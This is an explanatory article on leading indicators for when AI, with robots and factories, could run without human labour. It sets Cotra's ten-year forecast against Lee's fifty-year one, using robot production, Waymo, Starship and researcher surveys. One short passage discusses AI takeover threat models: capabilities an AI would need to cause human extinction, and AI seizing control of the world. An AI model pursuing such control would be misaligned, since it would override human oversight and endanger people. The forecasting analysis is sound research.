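# Indicators of when AI could operate without human labour

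## What self-sufficient AI means and what makes an indicator useful

Self-sufficient AI is a hypothetical stage at which AI systems, together with the robots, factories, mines and power plants that support them, could keep running and multiplying with no human labour, mental or physical. It does not exist today, and forecasters disagree widely about when it might. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, sets out two opposed views. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, thinks the milestone is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. Waiting to see who is right could take half a century, but leading indicators, which are measurable quantities that change well before the event itself,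 offer a way to find out sooner.

### Cotra's definition

Cotra defined the term in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, with only the machines people had left behind.

To pass, the AIs would first have to keep themselves running. Chips burn out and power lines come down, and with nobody alive to fix them, the AIs would have to direct large numbers of robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power plants, data centres and chips.

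Then they would have to multiply. For a while they could do this without building anything, by making their code more efficient or training smaller models to imitate larger ones, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those savings to run out. After that, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and construct buildings to house the chips and new power sources to run them. They would also have to build more robots to do all this. This whole process, from the mine to the running model, is the AI supply chain.

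The word "indefinitely" makes the test harder still. Growth over many orders of magnitude would exhaust some raw materials, so the AIs would need to find substitutes. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what humans know. To keep the threshold minimal, she requires the AIs only to copy themselves, not to train more capable successors, although she expects they would do that too.

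The AI supply chain has no clear boundary. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, pointed out that chip making depends on ores, logistics and thousands of component parts, which are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Anyone measuring how much of the chain machines already run must therefore first decide what to include in it.

### Capability, deployment and "AGI"

An AI system could have every skill on this list and still fail the test of self-sufficiency. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of power plants. If people still build and maintain them by hand because nobody has handed the work to AI-operated robots, the AIs would have too few robots to run the grid if all humans suddenly died. Cotra says they might improvise a solution, but they might not. Her milestone therefore depends on deployment (what people have put to work, and where) as well as capability.

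She regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations quickly once they can. She thinks anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her about something important, and that a definition based only on capability would hide the disagreement. Survey results suggest that many researchers do expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires economic deployment. The framing of the survey questions may explain some of that 69-year gap, but the report puts the effect of framing at only 10 to 15 years.

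Deployment also separates self-sufficient AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and other definitions refer only to cognitive tasks. These definitions are loose enough that the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, more or less met OpenAI's. Cotra disagreed, but did not think the dispute worth much effort. Self-sufficiency is much harder to argue about in this way, because nobody thinks today's data centres would still be running, let alone multiplying, a few years after losing all their technicians.

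Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has the definition closest to Cotra's. Coinlive reported that he would call an AI "AGI" if, once loaded into robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation alone after all humans vanished. Cotra's definition requires that the robot bodies Buterin assumes have actually been built, so the output of robot factories is evidence about when AI could meet her definition.

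### Weaker and stronger milestones

Cotra describes full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suspects that weaker ones will matter more for policy. The simplest way to define a weaker one is to assume that some people survive and specify how many the AIs would need, and with what skills. In a debate with Lee, she proposed a scenario in which a thousand unskilled people sustain an AI population. They wear head-mounted cameras, and the AI directs them through earpieces. No chip engineers remain, but the AI has the technical knowledge and needs people only for physical work. Lee accepted that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do, though he thought it would take far more than a thousand people.

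A later Planned Obsolescence post adds a scale that runs the other way, past the point of bare survival. For any sector of the economy, Cotra imagines removing all the humans and looks at what happens to output. In farming today output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters do not drive themselves out to the fields. She names three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines alone produce something, however slowly.
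- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the humans left. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner can no longer help a chess program.

The last of these, applied to the AI supply chain, is what Cotra calls AI production supremacy. Human involvement would then make results worse in mining, chip making, power generation and, she argues, practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check. She places this well past the first, barely self-sufficient AI. Adequacy in AI production is closer to self-sufficiency but slightly easier to reach, because a supply chain could make a few chips without humans and still wear out faster than it renews itself.

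The exact moment when AI becomes self-sufficient will probably be hard to see, so forecasters cannot simply wait for an announcement. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. She also argues that AIs could reach adequacy in AI research without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research over to them as soon as they could barely manage it.

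Forecasters who study catastrophic risk care about this milestone because AI systems that killed every human while still depending on human labour would also end their own existence. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer includes the ability to carry on without human support among four things he thinks an AI would need to cause human extinction. His team had started from the hypothesis that AI could not be shown to threaten extinction. The link holds only for extinction, since Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical tasks.

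### Robot terms

Most of the proposed indicators concern robots. This section introduces the vocabulary with the example of a robot that has to lift an egg out of its carton and lower it into a pan of water.

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with arms and a roughly human shape, though some counts include models that roll on wheels. An arm bolted to a counter that only moved eggs would be a specialised robot. A humanoid's elbow can only bend and straighten, so it has one degree of freedom, meaning one independent direction in which a joint can move. A shoulder like a human one has three, because it also swings sideways and twists. Actuators, which are motors with their gearing, move the joints. Touch sensors in the fingertips register pressure, which helps the robot hold an egg without cracking or dropping it.

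The controller is the software, now usually a trained neural network, that turns readings from the cameras and touch sensors into movements. A person in another room could instead steer the arms through a headset, which is called teleoperation. Success under teleoperation is evidence about the robot's hardware and the person's skill, but not about the controller. When Cotra and Lee argue about whether humanoids have bad "brains" or bad "bodies", the brain is the controller, and the body is the actuators, sensors and frame.

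Dimming the kitchen light or sliding the carton to the left is a perturbation. If the robot succeeded 90 times in 100 before the change and 45 times in 100 after it, its robustness, the share of its success rate that it keeps, is half. If some part of the robot breaks five times in 1,000 hours of work, its mean time between failures is 200 hours, or five 40-hour working weeks.

### The indicators that Cotra and Lee asked for

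Near the end of the debate, Collier asked what they would expect to see in the next two or three years if the ten-year forecast were on track. Cotra wanted a graph of how fast robot hands were improving and how fast factories were making humanoids. She also wanted robots to get better at handling slight changes in their surroundings, which Google DeepMind had shown robots doing in videos the year before. She said that total stagnation in this ability would push her dates back. Lee said that they mostly agreed, and that he would watch the number of humanoids and their capabilities, but particularly their cost and how easily their owners can repair them. If those improved faster than he expected, he would move his forecast earlier.

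Cotra also asked for a detailed map of the AI supply chain that shows what people and machines each do at every step. She would use it to estimate how many people the AIs still depend on and to track how that number shrinks.

These quantities can partly substitute for one another, which makes it harder to set a threshold for each. Lee thinks a world full of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still get most tasks done, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Slow progress on hands would therefore not be enough to support the long forecast if robot numbers were rising and costs falling quickly.

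The two also disagree about what the number of humanoid robots indicates. Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". He expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to a person, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the supply chain, although she grants that the last part may need humanoids or something more exotic. A year of rapid growth in factory automation and flat humanoid production would move their forecasts in different directions.

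Cotra also gives some weight to a route that wouldn't need a large population of humanoid robots, in which AI systems far more intelligent than any human direct laboratory work and develop tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. None of the robot measures would detect progress on this route, so a lack of growth in them would be evidence only against the robot route.

### Four tests of an indicator

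Economists have been choosing leading indicators for much longer than AI forecasters have. In *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) rated 122 economic series as guides to recessions and recoveries under six headings: economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past business cycles, consistency of timing, smoothness, and currency (prompt publication). Four tests suit indicators of self-sufficient AI. They are adapted from Moore and Shiskin's list and from more recent problems with AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their systems.

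**Does it track what matters?** Moore and Shiskin considered significance indispensable, and gave a series little weight unless it represented something with a key role in the process. AI benchmarks often fall short of this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found weaknesses in nearly every paper that introduced one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Similarly, a robot hand could score well on a dexterity test that uses toy blocks but be no use for changing a seized valve.

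**Does it move early enough?** An ideal business-cycle indicator would have a half-century record of turning a constant three to six months before the economy. Economists can check lead times against past recessions, but self-sufficient AI has never happened, so the case for any lead time has to rest on a causal mechanism. Humanoid robot production meets this standard because robots must be built before they can work in a mine. An indicator can also move too early. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, after which they can't show how much progress is still needed.

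An indicator is more useful when its data are published promptly. Moore and Shiskin had little use for a series that came out five or six months late. Such a delay hardly matters for a fifty-year forecast, but the RAND report warns that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. For robots, secrecy is a bigger problem than delay. A company may announce how many humanoids it has delivered but never release records of their repairs, which Lee cares about most.

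**Can an indicator rise without real progress?** *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic faults of AI benchmarks. A measure can also mislead without being gamed. OpenAI built GDPval at great expense, with hundreds of experts, to test AI on realistic tasks from across the US economy. Models matched the human experts soon after its release, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observed at the time that AI's economic effects remained muted. Robot shipments, the number of robots delivered to buyers in a given period, can rise while the machines sit in showrooms and research laboratories, and a video of a robot recovering a dropped part may be the best of fifty takes.

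## The case that it could come within ten years

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist by early 2031 and more likely than not would exist by early 2036. She expects companies to automate physical production at the same time as software, while AI systems become much more intelligent in general.

### Better controllers for robots that already exist

Humanoid robots already exist but do little useful work. Cotra thinks the main reason is weak controllers rather than weak bodies, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has studied the economics of advanced AI for about two decades, agrees. He said in a June 2024 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that a lack of smart, efficient controllers heavily limits robotics. If they are right, better software could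 make existing machines useful.

Some evidence suggests that robot hardware can do more than current software allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the general dexterity of today's robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but adds that surgical robots steered by a person can be gentler and more precise than human hands. One can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, according to its maker's advertisement. Surgical robots are specialised, so this shows that engineers can build precise hardware, not that humanoids already have it. Better evidence comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, which notes that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks using robots with only simple grippers.

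Cotra expects AI's physical skills to develop in the same way as its mental ones. Programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, each with its own method. Single models later became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. Self-driving cars fall between these two stages, since they can handle many different scenes but can only drive. Researchers have now begun to train robots by imitation learning, in which the controller copies human demonstrations, and by reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. Cotra considers this important because she expects it to produce controllers that can handle unfamiliar mining, construction and repair tasks.

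There is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. They estimated that better algorithms and improvements made after training each added roughly another threefold, so capabilities rose as if computation were growing more than thirtyfold a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that AI could do coding tasks that take people about an hour, and that the length of the tasks it could do was doubling roughly every six months. By May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take people 16 hours or more, which is about as far as METR's tests can reliably measure. All of this is progress in mental work, however, and does not show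 whether robots can do physical tasks such as loosening a bolt.

### From useful robots to enough robots

Cotra argues that if AI systems could operate today's robots well, they would already have many bodies, though she guesses that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output doubled every year, it would pass one million a year in 2031 and 16 million in 2035.

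Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but that trend is a shaky basis for this extrapolation. Denain and Rivière call the pace anomalous because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They still consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, even with ordinary human engineers and factory workers in charge. Manufacturing capacity therefore looks like a smaller obstacle to Cotra's date than the lack of a robot that many businesses would want to buy.

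### Why companies would automate the supply chain

Cotra expects rapid automation mainly because of a shortage of chips. She says AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips, and that it is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Robots and AI systems that could do the work of its technicians would let it open more factories, including in countries that lack trained staff. Shulman argued in 2024 that TSMC was underestimating AI demand. He also said chip makers find it hard to expand quickly because skilled workers take time to recruit and train, and may have to be fired if demand falls. He thought AI could supply the engineering skill while people did the physical work, until there were enough robots.

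Lee agreed in the debate that more chip factories would be profitable, but he was not sure that labour is the main constraint. He suspected that chip makers have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining staff are there to fix the machines. If so, further automation would be worthwhile only once robots could handle the difficult repairs.

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology is ready. The industry faces less regulation than one that sells to consumers, and its companies are already trying to automate their own research. They could also take over stages of production from suppliers that automate too slowly. Companies would train AI in advance on the most valuable jobs. She expects it to learn the rest by reading textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving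 by trial and error.

### An industrial base that builds itself

Today a company that adds machines without adding workers gets less and less out of each new machine. Shulman argues that capable robots would remove this limit, because industry could then manufacture its own labour. Robots would build factories, the factories would produce more robots, and output could keep doubling even if the human population stayed the same. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine a large collection of machines that make parts for one another and can reproduce as a group, without any single robot copying itself.

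They expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, much as in Cotra's earpiece scenario, and estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs. Factory output could therefore boom while AI still depended completely on human labour.

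Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly a robot population could first double. The first compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the original gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, the sector would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as its existing capital. The calculation leaves out labour costs, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect AI management to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, and settle on one year or less.

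Their second method, which they trust less, is to work out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the manufacturer may spread over ten years. If the number of robots had to double within one year, their earnings would also have to cover new factories within that year, so this part of the cost would rise tenfold. Allowing for this, and for the expense of building in a hurry, raises the estimate to one to two years. Free AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one year.

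Other estimates vary widely, mainly because they describe different stages of growth:

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Automated factories | 2.5 years | Factories can copy themselves in two years, and 75% of them work on doing so |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Humanoid robots | Under 6 months | A $100,000 robot earns five times a $50,000 salary and costs $25,000 a year to run |
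| Shulman, in 80,000 Hours | Energy supply | About 1 month | Solar technology improves by roughly another factor of ten |
| Shulman's version of a sceptic's case | Physical infrastructure | 1 to 4 years | Robot and solar manufacturing are already near their limits |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, at the fastest | Days or weeks | Machines could match the breeding rates of fruit flies or rats |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez | Robot economy, at the fastest | A few weeks, possibly hours | Machines could match the growth of grass or algae |

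The biological comparisons show that very fast replication is physically possible, but industry has to make complex equipment, such as lithography machines, that organisms don't need. The first few doublings matter much more than these comparisons for a forecast of 2036. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before experience in making them doubles the growth rate. They call their work a rough research note, and at one point they say the first doubling would take "a few years" instead of one year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

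Shulman accepts that growth would be slower if some essential step took a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for a crystal to grow, but he has not found a good example. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect permits to cause delays in some places, but they argue that a single country willing to waive them would soon have most of the world's industry.

These calculations show how much time Cotra's forecast leaves for growth, but not when robots will be able to do essentially all physical work, because they start from that point. Suppose that 100,000 fully capable robots exist at the start of 2031. If they double every year, there will be 3.2 million by the start of 2036, which is in the range she thinks an AI civilisation would need. If they double every two and a half years, there will be only 400,000, and human-run factories would have to make up the difference.

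### The route without robots

In Cotra's other route to self-sufficiency, very intelligent AI develops tiny self-replicating machines, with people and robots doing the laboratory work. Planned Obsolescence describes machines that would eventually resemble bacteria, using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen and replicating within hours. Davidson and Hadshar also expect small machines to reproduce faster than large ones, but they expect tiny machines to normally come last, after robot factories have reached their physical limits. They allow that AI could develop them sooner.

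The dispute over this route is about how much intelligence alone can achieve. Cotra finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low, because she does not know how quickly such systems could discover radically new technology. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

Robot indicators would not measure progress on this route, so they can lower Cotra's forecast only so far. Someone who gave the route a 10% chance of success by 2036 would have to keep their overall probability at 10% or more, even if every robotics company failed. Progress would show up in AI systems' laboratory discoveries, which an AI company or government might keep secret.

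### What would lengthen Cotra's forecast

Cotra said slower progress would be likely if robots did not get any better at handling small changes, or if the AI supply chain was not being automated. If people were still doing the same jobs in chip factories and power plants in two or three years, that would count against her forecast even if laboratory robots had improved.

She also asks why robots do not have better hands, and whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production grows. But if nobody knows how to build one at any price, the body is a serious bottleneck after all, and better controllers will not be enough.

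### Does mental ability lead to physical ability?

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from AI's rapid progress at mental work that it will soon control robots well. Davidson and Hadshar, who expect very fast industrial growth eventually, give reasons for a delay. Mental work leaves documents and other records that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Physical tasks are also more varied and involve real-world complications that software avoids. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same.

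Shulman answers that controlling a body is something the brain does. People can learn to operate machines remotely and to do robotics research, so an AI that could do everything a human brain does could do both. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about Tesla's Optimus robot. He asks people to picture a superintelligent AI steering the robot's arms to weld parts and drive screws, and says that such an AI would by definition learn from data at least as efficiently as a person.

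This argument is convincing for an AI that matches people at everything, but AI could become excellent at code and mathematics long before that. In January 2026 Cotra herself wrote that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. A robot repairing an unfamiliar machine would need both. Her case is stronger if AI helps indirectly, by automating the research that leads to better robot controllers. That research would still need data from physical robots or from simulations accurate enough to replace them.

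The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't clearly favour her either. Cars had adequate bodies from the start, yet Lee points out that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago and that the remaining errors took unpredictably long to remove. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the roboticist Melonee Wise says that many factories expect 99.99% reliability, and that the humanoid maker Agility has reached this only in some applications. A controller that can do a thousand jobs fairly well might still not be reliable enough to replace a person in any of them.

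Tracking robots whose hardware stays the same would test this step directly. If Cotra is right about controllers, a given robot should succeed at more tasks with each new version of its software, and its performance under a skilled remote operator should show how much room for improvement remains. If its success rate barely changed over the next two or three years while AI kept improving at coding and mathematics, AI's mental ability would be a poor guide to when robots can do physical work.

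## The case that it will take several decades

Lee expects a shortage of good robot bodies, rather than of cognitive skills, to delay self-sufficient AI. In the debate, Cotra recalled a tweet in which he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive skills for self-sufficiency within ten years. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, the earliest that sounds plausible to him. His median is 50 years, or around 2076.

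### From a prototype to a billion robots

Lee has a strong intuition, from years of writing about self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, that physical products take longer than people expect. A software company can copy a finished program almost for free, but a robot maker has to raise capital, build factories and get regulatory approval.

The robot also has to be worth making in large numbers. Lee thinks today's humanoids are well short of the human body in balance and in handling objects, partly because, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues, they lack anything like human touch. He is at least as worried about durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. If an elbow motor wore out every week and the robot had to go back to the factory, it would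 be too expensive to use.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady annual doubling of production if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were as good as human ones. Lee said that growth in manufacturing and the fall in cost are very predictable once they start, but that the robots would still have to be easy to repair.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the characteristics of a human worker to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. That would be fast growth, with the number of robots doubling every six to fourteen months from a first batch of 1,000. His forecast is long mainly because he expects the prototype to take a long time. Subtracting 10 to 20 years from his median of 50 years leaves roughly 30 to 40 years for the prototype, although medians do not subtract exactly.

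He also requires more robots than the millions Cotra has in mind. Going from three million to 100 million takes about five doublings, or five years at one doubling a year, so the higher requirement explains little of the 40-year difference between their forecasts.

Lee thinks machines made of steel and plastic may never match the human body at some tasks. A cut finger heals, for example, and no manufacturer knows how to build a machine that heals itself. He compares this to flight, where aircraft outdo birds in some respects but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. The comparison also suggests an objection, because aircraft are useful to airlines without being able to land on branches. Similarly, a robot workforce would only have to do the jobs in the AI supply chain, and people or AIs could redesign many of those jobs to suit robots.

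### Starship's delivery robots

About six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship Technologies' delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they didn't spread that widely. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that making the robots reliable and repairable took a lot of engineering, that they still needed human maintenance, and that profit margins were thin.

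Starship Technologies' fleet of delivery robots has grown steadily from a very small base. Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, a Swedish article that draws on The Economist, gives 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 at the end of 2025, so the fleet doubled about every 20 months. Starship Technologies (2026) reported more than 3,000 in June. The company wants 12,000 by 2027, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*. If the fleet kept doubling at that past rate, it would reach about 5,600 robots at the end of 2027 and a million around 2040.

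Starship is also leaving college campuses, where Lee first saw its robots. It had served more than 60 American campuses, and King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reports that it will move 1,200 robots from them to cities and focus on groceries and hot food. The robots evidently worked on campus, but the company expects to do better elsewhere.

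Starship told journalists that its staff now step in to help its robots about 87% less often per kilometre than they used to. But the fleet is 19 times larger than in 2018. If the 87% drop covers the same years and each robot drives as far as before, staff step in about two and a half times as often in total.

Starship says that after twelve years of development it is close to making deliveries for less than £1 each. Its robots weigh about 35 kilograms and travel at walking pace, so they face fewer safety problems than cars. They also have far fewer joints to wear out than humanoids. This supports Lee's view, since a much simpler machine has taken twelve years to approach a competitive price.

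The example is less convincing as a guide to demand. Delivering lunch earns very little, and Collier pointed out in the debate that the incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger and clearer. Investors would put up with expensive, fragile robots for longer if each one increased the supply of AI chips.

### Waymo's self-driving taxis

Lee uses Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to illustrate how hard the last errors are to predict. Around 2016, when Waymo's software was 99% accurate, observers hoped to extrapolate to 99.99%, or from one failure in 100 cases to one in 10,000. Each improvement makes the remaining failures rarer, so engineers need more driving to find them, and fixing one may not help with the next.

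Waymo took until May 2024 to reach about 50,000 paid rides a week, but has grown much faster since. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company passed 500,000 a week in 2026. That is a doubling roughly every eight months. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on a single day in September. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage within a week in October.

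Waymo's fleet is still small. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* cites an October Semafor report of about 4,000 vehicles, with a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If the fleet grew as fast as rides have, it would reach a million vehicles in five or six years.

Waymo's recent growth therefore weakens Lee's argument about scaling. Eight years passed between 99% accuracy and 50,000 rides a week, but ridership then grew tenfold in just over two years. A forecast based only on ridership before 2024 would have missed how quickly the service could expand once the software was good enough.

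Humanoid makers may find it harder to expand this quickly. Waymo buys its cars from established manufacturers, and Hyundai has said it intends to build tens of thousands for it. Humanoid makers have no comparable industry to buy finished bodies from. Waymo still employs remote operators for difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain the cars, so the number of rides can grow tenfold while the service still depends on people.

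Self-driving cars also still fail in rare situations. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Waymo's own data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. But on 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day one tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the company responded by suspending freeway rides everywhere it offered them. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still fail in situations that most people would handle easily, and a supply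 chain without people would have nobody to take over when that happened.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers also contain some very late dates, but these are harder to interpret than they look. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers for the organisation AI Impacts. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called full automation of labour.

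An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They have been decades apart in every round of the survey:

| Survey taken | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the most recent round of the survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey covers 1,580 researchers, and only about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey drew its sample from conferences and journals where those companies now publish less.

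Both questions in the 2023 questionnaire included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so the questionnaire does not support Sarma and colleagues' view that the later date also requires deployment. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, but the gap between the two dates is poor evidence that researchers expect a long delay between inventing capable machines and using them.

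Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents answered the question about all occupations only after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Respondents were told only in the question about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They may also have pictured physical work when considering occupations but not when considering tasks.

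The last explanation would help Lee most, but the evidence for it is mixed. Respondents thought AI would need 17 years to be able to wire a new house, but expected most of the survey's 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. However, when they named the jobs that would be automated last, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science. Those answers do not suggest that slow progress in robotics was their main reason for a late date.

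Small changes in wording have large effects on the answers throughout the survey. When respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, their combined answer was 17 years away, but when others gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit curves to the answers and combine them.

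Neither survey date is a forecast of self-sufficient AI. Full automation of labour includes jobs that an AI population would not need, such as selling clothes to people. But full automation only requires that the machines could be built, while Cotra's definition requires them to exist in large numbers. In the latest survey round, Lee's 2076 falls between the two dates and Cotra's 2036 comes before both. This favours Lee only slightly, because the date for full automation moved 66 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

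### Could AI-assisted engineering break the pattern?

Lee said that, besides lower costs and easier repairs, a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. If employers could use them for a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. He gave no thresholds, so it is unclear whether the current growth in humanoid output, driven mostly by research and marketing buyers, already counts.

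A more basic objection is that people did most of the engineering behind Starship and Waymo, while future robot companies will have far more help from AI. AI companies already use AI heavily in their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

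These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much work AI does, not how much sooner results arrive. AI research is also unusually easy to automate, since it is mostly digital and success is often easy to measure. Checking that a robot is durable takes much longer. To show directly that an elbow motor lasts 10,000 hours, an engineer has to run it for nearly 14 months. Harsher conditions can wear it out sooner, but then the engineer has to trust that the result applies to normal use. AI could design a better motor much faster, but engineers would still have to wait for the test.

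When self-sufficient AI arrives depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If AI tripled the pace of robotics research from now on, the 30 to 40 years that Lee's forecast seems to allow for a good prototype would shrink to between 10 and 13. With another 10 to 20 years for production, self-sufficient AI would arrive in 20 to 33 years, much earlier than his median but still well after Cotra's. Reaching her date would take a fivefold speed-up of both stages, including building the factories.

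Lee is open to AI having the necessary cognitive skills within ten years, so this objection is hard for him to dismiss. An AI that could run every part of a chip factory, given enough robot bodies, should also be very good at designing those bodies. To keep his median at 50 years, he has to believe that testing, construction and regulation would take decades even with excellent engineers, or that the robots need a technology that is very hard to discover. If a humanoid went from working prototype to competitive cost in much less than Starship's twelve years, that would be evidence against both beliefs.

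## Are robot hands good enough? Measuring dexterity

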